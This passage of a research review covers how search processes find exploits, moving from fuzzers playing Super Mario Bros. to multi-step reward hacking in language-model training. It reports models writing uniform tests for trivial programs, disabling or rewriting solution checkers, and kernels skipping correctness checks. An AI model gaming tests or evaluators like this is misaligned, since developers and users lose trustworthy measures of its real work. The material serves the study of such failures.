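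The record also contains only positions, so this search would not save partial progress toward the corridor game's door trick or toward the short pause that triggers the Q\*bert bug.

### Marking what counts as progress in Super Mario

Software engineers face a similar problem when they use fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of slightly altered inputs. A popular fuzzer called AFL keeps an input for further alteration if it makes the software run new code or move between two pieces of code in a new way. This works badly for a game like Super Mario Bros., where the input is a series of button presses. Once Mario has run and jumped a few times, getting further through the level mostly runs the same code again, so AFL is unlikely to keep the input that got him there.

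*IJON* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2020) lets a person mark values in the software that the fuzzer should track, usually with a single line of code. In Super Mario Bros., these are Mario's coordinates. A typical marking command makes the fuzzer keep any input that sets a new record for one value at a given second value, such as the furthest right Mario has reached at a particular height. The fuzzer still alters inputs at random, but it can build on partial progress, much as Go-Explore does with its saved positions.

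In *SandPuppy*, Paliath, Trickel and colleagues compare IJON with AFL on all 32 levels of the game, with three runs per level. They also test their own system, SandPuppy, which chooses the values automatically. It records how every whole-number variable changes during an hour of fuzzing, then selects those that behave like counters, categories or pairs of coordinates. In the programs they checked, it picked every variable that IJON's creators had marked by hand, including Mario's position.

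| | AFL | IJON | SandPuppy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels completed at least once, out of 32 | 4 | 28 | 30 |
| Successful runs, out of 96 | 5 | 82 | 86 |

AFL and SandPuppy started from the same inputs and ran for up to 200 hours. IJON's results seem to come from the original experiment, so its computing budget may have been different. But budget is unlikely to explain AFL's failures, because on level 6-1 the median AFL run got 47% of the way in about two and a half hours and no further in the remaining time. IJON and SandPuppy completed that level in every run. None of these programs trains a neural network, so policy capacity played no part.

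SandPuppy completed two levels that IJON could not. Paliath and colleagues think this was because SandPuppy runs several fuzzers side by side, each tracking different values, and shares their inputs. One fuzzer can then continue from a position where another is stuck.

Completing a level is the intended goal, so this experiment measures how deeply a fuzzer searches, not whether it discovers exploits. But *Nyx-Net* (Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues, 2021) reports that its fuzzer used a glitch to complete a level that IJON's creators had thought impossible. The level may have been 2-1, where changes made to the game for these experiments stop Mario from using a spring he needs.

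Nyx-Net saves the complete state of the machine partway through an input and tries many continuations from there. It completed most levels 10 to 30 times faster than AFL with IJON. If a level takes 2,000 button presses and the fuzzer changes only the last 100, starting from a saved state avoids 95% of the play and allows up to 20 times as many attempts in the same time. With enough machines working in parallel, Nyx-Net completed some levels in less time than it takes to play them perfectly once. IJON's marks help in a different way, by changing which attempts the search builds on. AFL's long stall on level 6-1 suggests that faster attempts alone would not have been enough.

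### Bugs in ordinary software

SandPuppy's advantage was smaller on PcapPlusPlus, a library for handling network traffic. Five fuzzers with equal time and computing power found 11 previously unknown bugs between them. SandPuppy found 10, LAFIntel 9, AFL++ (a newer version of AFL) 6, RedQueen 4 and the original AFL 3. The total of 11 excludes any bug that all five missed, so these scores overstate how thorough the fuzzers were.

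Running faulty code may not be enough to reveal a bug. All five fuzzers ran the code containing one of the two bugs that only SandPuppy found, but this bug appears only when a calculated length has a suitable value. SandPuppy was tracking that length. A fuzzer that records only which code has run would mark this part of the program as explored.

Vadayath, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIJon*, tested whether a language model could add the marks instead of a person. They asked GPT-4.1 to mark the code of Super Mario Bros., then used the fuzzer to play each of 28 levels in three eight-hour runs. The fuzzer solved the same 18 levels with the model's marks as with the original human ones. With the model's marks, individual levels took anywhere from about a third as long to more than four times as long, but the average time was almost the same. IJON's code had been public for years, so the model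 may have seen similar marks during training.

They then used language models to mark the programs in Magma, a collection of real software with known bugs. Compared with AFL++ without marks, the marked version triggered 16 bugs faster and 18 more slowly. Marks made by human experts gave similar results, so the language models' choices do not seem to have been the problem. Marking only one bug at a time did not consistently improve results either.

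The marks did change where the fuzzer spent its effort, but not always usefully. With one bug, TIF012, the fuzzer reached the relevant code about 4 million times before triggering it. By the end of the 24-hour run, it had reached that code almost 64 million times, so most of this effort went to a bug it had already found. Marks work well in Super Mario Bros. because moving right is nearly always progress and there is always more of the level ahead. In ordinary software, a new value of a marked variable may bring the fuzzer no closer to a bug, but the fuzzer still keeps the input and spends time on it.

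RUB-SysSec's *IJON SPACE EXPLORER*, the notes to IJON's code, recommends a partial remedy: running the marked version alongside several ordinary fuzzers, which can pick up the inputs that solve a difficult part of the program and ignore the intermediate ones. Vadayath and colleagues followed this advice and ran an ordinary copy of AFL++ alongside the marked one, but still found no overall gain on Magma.

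## Multi-step reward hacking in language models

In the cases so far, language models only helped other programs search, by marking code for a fuzzer or, in Motif, by supplying rewards. Developers also train language models themselves by reinforcement learning, to solve mathematics problems, write code and use software tools. These models have already learned about many exploits from vast amounts of text, so they are far more likely to take each step of one than a program that chooses actions at random.

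### How a language model explores

For each training task, the model writes several complete answers, choosing every token at random according to its own probabilities. If it has tools, an answer is a whole series of commands and their results. A program then scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO, which compares each answer with the others for the same task. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, write the resulting signal for an answer with reward q as

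a = (q − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average reward for that task and σ is the standard deviation. If one answer in eight earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful answer gets a signal of +2.6 and each of the others −0.4. A single lucky exploit on a task that the model otherwise fails can therefore have a strong effect.

Prior knowledge determines how soon a model first finds an exploit by chance. If a model picked tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000, even an exploit of two exact tokens would take 10 billion attempts on average. If an exploit takes ten steps and a pretrained model takes each with probability 0.3, the model succeeds about once in 170,000 attempts. If training on ordinary tasks then makes the model better at using the same tools and raises each probability to 0.6, it succeeds about once in 165 attempts.

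In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect measured how the starting frequency of an exploit affects training. A model with a billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using a particular word. Each word had its own training run of 100 steps.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories used it |
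|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits emerge slowly but are not safe, and that no exploit is too rare for training to find. The experiment supports this only for moderately rare exploits. All six percentages match counts out of 640 stories, which would mean "Tuesday" appeared once before training. At that rate, the run's 12,800 stories would contain the word about 20 times even if the model learned nothing. An exploit that appears once in a billion answers would almost certainly not appear in a run this size, so training would have nothing to reinforce.

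Using a rewarded word is also a single choice. It doesn't show how training treats an exploit whose early steps earn nothing by themselves.

### Crediting each step separately

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, studies multi-step reward hacking. It defines this as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward through several steps, at least two of which are necessary together but not sufficient individually.

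In their main experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solves a programming problem, such as deciding whether a triangle has at least two equal sides, in two steps. The model first writes ten tests, each consisting of an input and the expected output. A fixed copy of the model rates whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. The model then writes a program, and its reward depends mainly on how many of its own tests the program passes. The reward for the tests counts a tenth as much.

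The exploit is to write ten correct tests that all have the same answer. If every test triangle has two equal sides, a program that always returns "True" passes them all. The model needs both the uniform tests and the trivial program, because the tests earn no extra reward when the model writes them, and the program would fail a varied set.

The model learned this exploit under ordinary reinforcement learning. Its training reward was high, but its programs did badly on held-out tests. The alternative method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), produced a lower training reward but better programs. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds.

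The methods differ in which rewards count towards an action. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action at step i with everything that follows,

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T,

sometimes with a discount for later rewards. MONA credits it only with

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing the actual outcome. In the programming task, the rating of the tests plays this role.

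In an invented example, the model's tests earn a reward of 0.1 for good ratings, whether they are varied or identical. The program it then writes earns 0.6 on varied tests and 1.0 on identical ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the varied tests are credited with 0.7 and the identical ones with 1.1, so the model learns to write identical tests. Under MONA, both are credited with 0.1, so the model has no incentive to make the tests easy for itself.

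Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that the model tried the exploit under both methods but learned it only under ordinary reinforcement learning. Exploration therefore cannot explain the difference, and neither can capacity or prior knowledge, because both methods started from the same model. A learner can find an exploit repeatedly and still not adopt it if the reward arrives too late to count towards the steps that made it possible. The NetHack experiments, by contrast, did not establish whether the unsuccessful agents never met the hallucination exploit or met it and failed to learn it.

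The experiment provides less evidence about how hard such exploits are to find, because this one has only two steps, and both are easy for a model that can program. To leave room for improvement, the researchers also told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this affected its exploration in subtle ways.

A second task suggests that training can reach a more complicated exploit gradually. The model summarized a loan application, then approved or rejected it based only on the summary. It was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, but ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to let nationality influence the summary. At first, the exploit needed little cooperation between the two steps. Later in training, the model found a version that relied on both steps and earned more reward. The simple exploit served as a rewarded intermediate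 stage, like the forts and ramps that preceded box riding in hide-and-seek.

For longer sequences, the researchers used a small grid in which an agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and get the reward twice. The researchers calculated the best policy directly from the rules of the grid, so exploration played no part. The policy completed the task as intended when they counted rewards only a short way ahead, but it blocked the camera when they counted rewards further ahead.

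MONA limits performance because an agent trained this way won't learn a good long-term plan unless the overseer can recognize its early steps as useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught it. In the grid, the noisier the overseer's judgement was, the further ahead the agent had to count rewards to do well, which brings back the risk of exploits.

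MONA's protection also disappears if the approval depends on real outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision, then calculated the approval by scoring the result. The model being trained learned to influence the frozen copy, and the exploit returned. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step, such as writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers.

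### Examples and hints in place of exploration

If a model rarely tries an exploit, a few examples can replace a long search. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the program that checks its solution. It can solve the puzzle, replace the numbers with easier ones, or make the checker accept any answer. The researchers separately compared each answer with the original puzzle, so they could count every successful exploit.

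When researchers trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then took models that had not cheated and first trained them to imitate 15,599 solutions from o4-mini, a stronger model. About 1.2% of these solutions, or fewer than 200, involved cheating. The cheating solutions stayed in the data because the researchers kept every solution that the checker accepted, which is a common way to select training data.

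After imitating these solutions, the models still almost never cheated. Once reinforcement learning began, cheating rose within 100 steps in most of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated in 96% of its answers in the final test. Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero.

The examples also affected which exploit the models used. After seeing them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the checker, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained with the same reward but discovered cheating by reinforcement learning alone, instead changed the target to a number it could reach.

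These exploits take only a few edits. Any model that can program can write a checker that always returns "True", so the examples probably taught the models little that was new. They mainly made the models more likely to try it. In the simple formula for blind search, the examples raised p without changing N.

The comparison is weakened because the models that saw the cheating examples also saw more than 15,000 honest ones, which could have changed their behaviour in other ways. A second experiment avoids this by fixing the number of examples at 2,000 and varying the share that cheated. Three smaller models began to cheat sooner when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. Llama 3.2 3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time at all three shares, even though the 5% set contained only 100 cheating examples. The same model had cheated less than 20% of the time after seeing the larger collection,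 which contained more cheating examples. The proportion of cheating examples therefore seems to matter more than their number, as Khalifa and colleagues also conclude.

Khalifa and colleagues note that other researchers, including a team at Anthropic, have reported the same kind of test tampering in production training. In such systems, knowledge of the exploit could come from pretraining, from another model's answers or from the task itself. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of programming problems designed to supply this knowledge through the task. Each description includes a hint, presented as a specification, log or error message, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. A model that follows such a hint has not found the exploit by random exploration, even if nobody told it to cheat.

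Even a prohibition can act as a hint and help a model find an exploit sooner. In one of Prime Intellect's experiments, the hidden reward was for the word "silver". The billion-parameter model began using the word regularly at step 64 without any extra instruction, but at step 41 when the prompt told it not to write about metals or metallic colours. The same instruction sped up the exploit in a model with 3 billion parameters, from step 66 to step 53. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made related words more likely. Each result is a single comparison, so chance may account for some of the difference.

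Models can also supply their own hints by remembering earlier attempts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) placed the answer to the word game Wordle where a model could find it, then had each model play ten games in a row with a record of its previous games. Three models found the answer, often only after several games, and almost always used the exploit again afterwards. Two others never found it. The models' parameters did not change between games, so the record alone made a rare discovery repeatable, much as Go-Explore's archive let it return to rare positions.

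### Does training reach answers the base model would never give?

Researchers could find a model's future exploits by sampling many answers before training if reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally, but not if it can reach entirely new solutions. The evidence comes mostly from tasks that models solve legitimately, but it is relevant to exploits too, because the training algorithm treats them like any other answer with a high score.

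Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with the base models from which they started. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If p is the chance that a single answer is correct, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass all the tests by guessing.

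Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem in many attempts. In an invented example, a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the average chance of at least one success falls from 96% to 50%.

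Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mainly makes a model's existing solutions more reliable, but they found that training it on a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems it could solve. The cheating examples in Countdown-Code may have similarly extended the range of exploits.

The ProRL paper, which introduced a method for much longer reinforcement learning, disputed this, arguing that the pattern appears only where the base model is already well trained and that training can add a great deal elsewhere. The method includes several measures to keep the model exploring. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the resulting models on 3,404 questions, allowing up to 16,384 attempts on some of them. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model did not, but failed to solve 175 that the base model did.

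The results varied by task. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, an earlier ProRL model succeeded in 96% of single attempts, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved every puzzle given 2,048 attempts. On three other types of puzzle, the ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. So training may help models find new solutions on some tasks, though the overall loss was larger than the gain.

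A base model that fails every sampled attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it, because a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, however small. After 256 failures, the 95% upper limit for the chance of success is about 1.2% per attempt, and after 16,384 failures it is about 0.02%. A training run can include millions of answers, enough to find solutions with probabilities well below either limit. In practice, it matters whether the model produces a solution often enough for it to appear within the training budget.

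*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can make real gains even as its pass@256 score falls. Training typically uses eight answers per problem. If even one is correct, the model can probably already solve that problem within 256 attempts, so further training on it cannot improve pass@256 and may reduce the variety of answers. When the paper tracked individual problems, some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while a larger number that the base model had solved were no longer solved within 256 attempts.

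They also trained only on problems where all eight of the model's current answers were wrong, and this raised pass@256 above the base model's score on difficult benchmarks. Since there were no correct answers to reinforce, the training must have worked by making wrong answers less likely. The methods that Prakash and Buvanesh tested, by contrast, learned nothing from a batch of failures. A learner that moves away from failed attempts keeps exploring even before it finds a correct answer.

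The lists of problems gained and lost are quite noisy. An unchanged model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 23% chance of failing every attempt in one set of 256 and succeeding at least once in the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) provide a useful check in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*. They trained a model to answer questions by searching a small collection of texts, then compared it with its base model on three sets of 100 problems, with 64 attempts per problem. On mathematics, which it was not trained on, the model gained three problems and lost three.

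The trained model gained five questions and lost one on each of two types: those that needed two separate searches, and those where the second search depended on the first. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model must first look up who the director is. Repeated attempts limited to one search cannot replace the second search, so the number of steps matters separately from the number of samples. If training had no effect, a split at least as uneven as the combined ten gains and two losses would occur about 4% of the time, which is reasonable evidence of a small expansion.

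However, the improvement came mainly from how the model used the information it found, and less from what it searched for. This is another case of the model performing familiar actions better, and it does not show that the model learns to find much longer action sequences through training.

Training can also stop a model from finding rare solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes how a model may commit to a wrong approach before it has sampled a rare correct one. The same could happen with exploits. A model that learns early to earn most of the reward honestly, or by a simple exploit, may stop producing the unusual answers that would have led to a more complicated exploit.

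### Evolving GPU code

A search can also use a language model without retraining it. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for speeding up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version. Language models first translate ordinary machine-learning code into a kernel. An evolutionary search then repeatedly prompts them for improved versions, tests these for correctness and speed, and builds on the best.

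The changes here come from a language model rather than from the random noise that led to the Q\*bert bug, so most of them are at least plausible code. Selection then preserves partial progress, so an exploit that needs several changes could develop over several rounds, as long as each change raised the program's score.

Sakana AI announced that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard ones. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), some turned out to be bogus after a Twitter user examined them. Sakana AI then acknowledged, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that its system had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code and had sometimes used it to skip the correctness check.

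Selection for speed strongly favours such an exploit. Suppose a correct kernel takes 1 millisecond and a legitimate improvement cuts that to 0.8 milliseconds. A kernel that skips most of the work and still passes the check might take 0.01 milliseconds. It would be far faster than any correct kernel, so the search would select it and build on it.

The case shows that evolutionary search with a language model can find an exploit in its own evaluation code, but not that evolution was necessary. Researchers could test this by asking the same language models for an equal number of kernels without selecting among them. If the exploit appeared about as often, the models' prior knowledge would be enough to explain it. If it appeared only after several rounds of selection, the search would explain more of the result.

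Lange and colleagues responded with a benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions and added language models that check for correctness. A very large improvement can also be a sign of an exploit. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a reinforcement learning run in which a model's score on one programming benchmark rose by about 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. Scores on other benchmarks did not jump in the same way, so the company became suspicious and soon found an exploit.

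### Model size and number of samples

In a traffic simulator, larger networks exploited a flawed reward more often. Results for language models are less consistent, as these comparisons show.

| Experiment | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzle, reinforcement learning alone (Khalifa and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to cheat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not |
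| Arithmetic puzzle, after the large set of examples (Khalifa and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B cheated less than 20% of the time | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 96%, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero |
| Hidden reward for "silver" (Prime Intellect) | 1 billion parameters: step 64 | 3 billion parameters: step 66 |

Size may matter more where the model has to understand how the scoring works. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters cheated in only 8% of cases and showed little understanding of the evaluator when questioned directly. The paper describes a size threshold in this environment. But understanding did not always lead to cheating. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored highest on understanding but cheated in 48% of cases, less often than the other instruction-tuned models.

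The experiments by Deng and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of model size from that of the number of samples. They recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and between 16 and 64 answers per problem. The problems contained one of two loopholes. In one version, the model could supply its own test function, and in the other, it could see example tests and write a program that returned the expected outputs. They measured how many training steps it took before the model cheated in at least half of its answers.

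Sampling more answers per problem could let the model reach this threshold in fewer training steps. If a model cheats in 1% of its answers, a group of 16 contains at least one such answer 15% of the time, and a group of 64 does so 47% of the time. But if the number of problems per step stays the same, groups of 64 use four times as many samples per step as groups of 16, so reaching the threshold in fewer steps doesn't necessarily take fewer samples.

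The frequency of cheating before training was not enough to predict when it would take over. Some models that cheated more often at the start took longer to reach the threshold. The order of the problems had a large effect. Cheating reached the threshold 96.6% later, on average, under four orderings that the researchers had designed to delay it than under four simpler orderings of the same problems. Starting with easy problems tended to bring cheating forward, possibly because this left the hard problems together at the end, where the model had few correct answers to compete with the exploit.

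The evidence on model size is indirect. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks how often a model answers each problem correctly, cheats or fails, and how each training step changes those frequencies. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, then sampled the larger model's answers before training and used the simulator to predict when that model would start cheating. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five actual runs of the larger model to predict the median of five others gave an error of 23.5%, which shows how much the timing varies by chance. The larger model's behaviour seems to have depended mostly on its starting frequencies and the training settings, and much less on a separate effect of size.

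Both loopholes let the model cheat within a single answer, so these runs don't show how size affects the search for longer exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses tasks with several tool calls and compares two related models of the same size. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of safety evaluations, DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. Capacity cannot explain this 23-fold difference, but the models' training differed in more than one respect. The review also warns against inferring an effect of size from exploit rates in different models, because their training, prompts and tasks usually differ too. A direct test would need models of different sizes that start out equally likely to take each step of the same long exploit.
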